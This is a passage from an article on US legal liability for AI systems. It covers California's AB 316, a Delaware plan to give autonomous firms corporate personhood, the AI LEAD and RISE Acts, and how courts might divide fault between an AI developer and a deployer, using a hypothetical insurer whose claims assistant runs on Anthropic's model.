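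AB 316 also doesn't determine who pays if the AI system runs its own company. In July 2026, Delaware officials announced a plan to grant corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal. Unless such a firm had to carry insurance, a victim might win a judgment against it but collect nothing because it had no assets.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people and governments sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings or unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, which would help small companies that have to accept standard terms.

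Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limitations. That could improve disclosure, but a doctor can't test a model as thoroughly as its developer can. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

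### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

The lawsuits so far give little guidance on how to divide damages between a developer and a separate deployer. OpenAI is both in the ChatGPT cases. Air Canada's supplier took no part in *Moffatt*, Mobley sued only the vendor, and *Garcia* settled before a jury could compare Google's role with Character.AI's. The lawyer Yaghoubtil noted in a January 2026 preview of California cases on Crowell & Moring's website that the division of fault between AI companies and their users was also untested.

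In a case involving the hypothetical insurer whose claims assistant runs on Anthropic's model, an American court would still have to decide whether the model is a product or a service, whether the insurer could rely on Anthropic's safety claims without testing them, and whether Anthropic had to guard against a misuse that only the insurer could see. Judges could also disagree about how much weight to give a contract in which the insurer accepted responsibility for everything its users typed. Both companies would have good reason to settle before a court answered these questions, since neither would want an unfavourable precedent.
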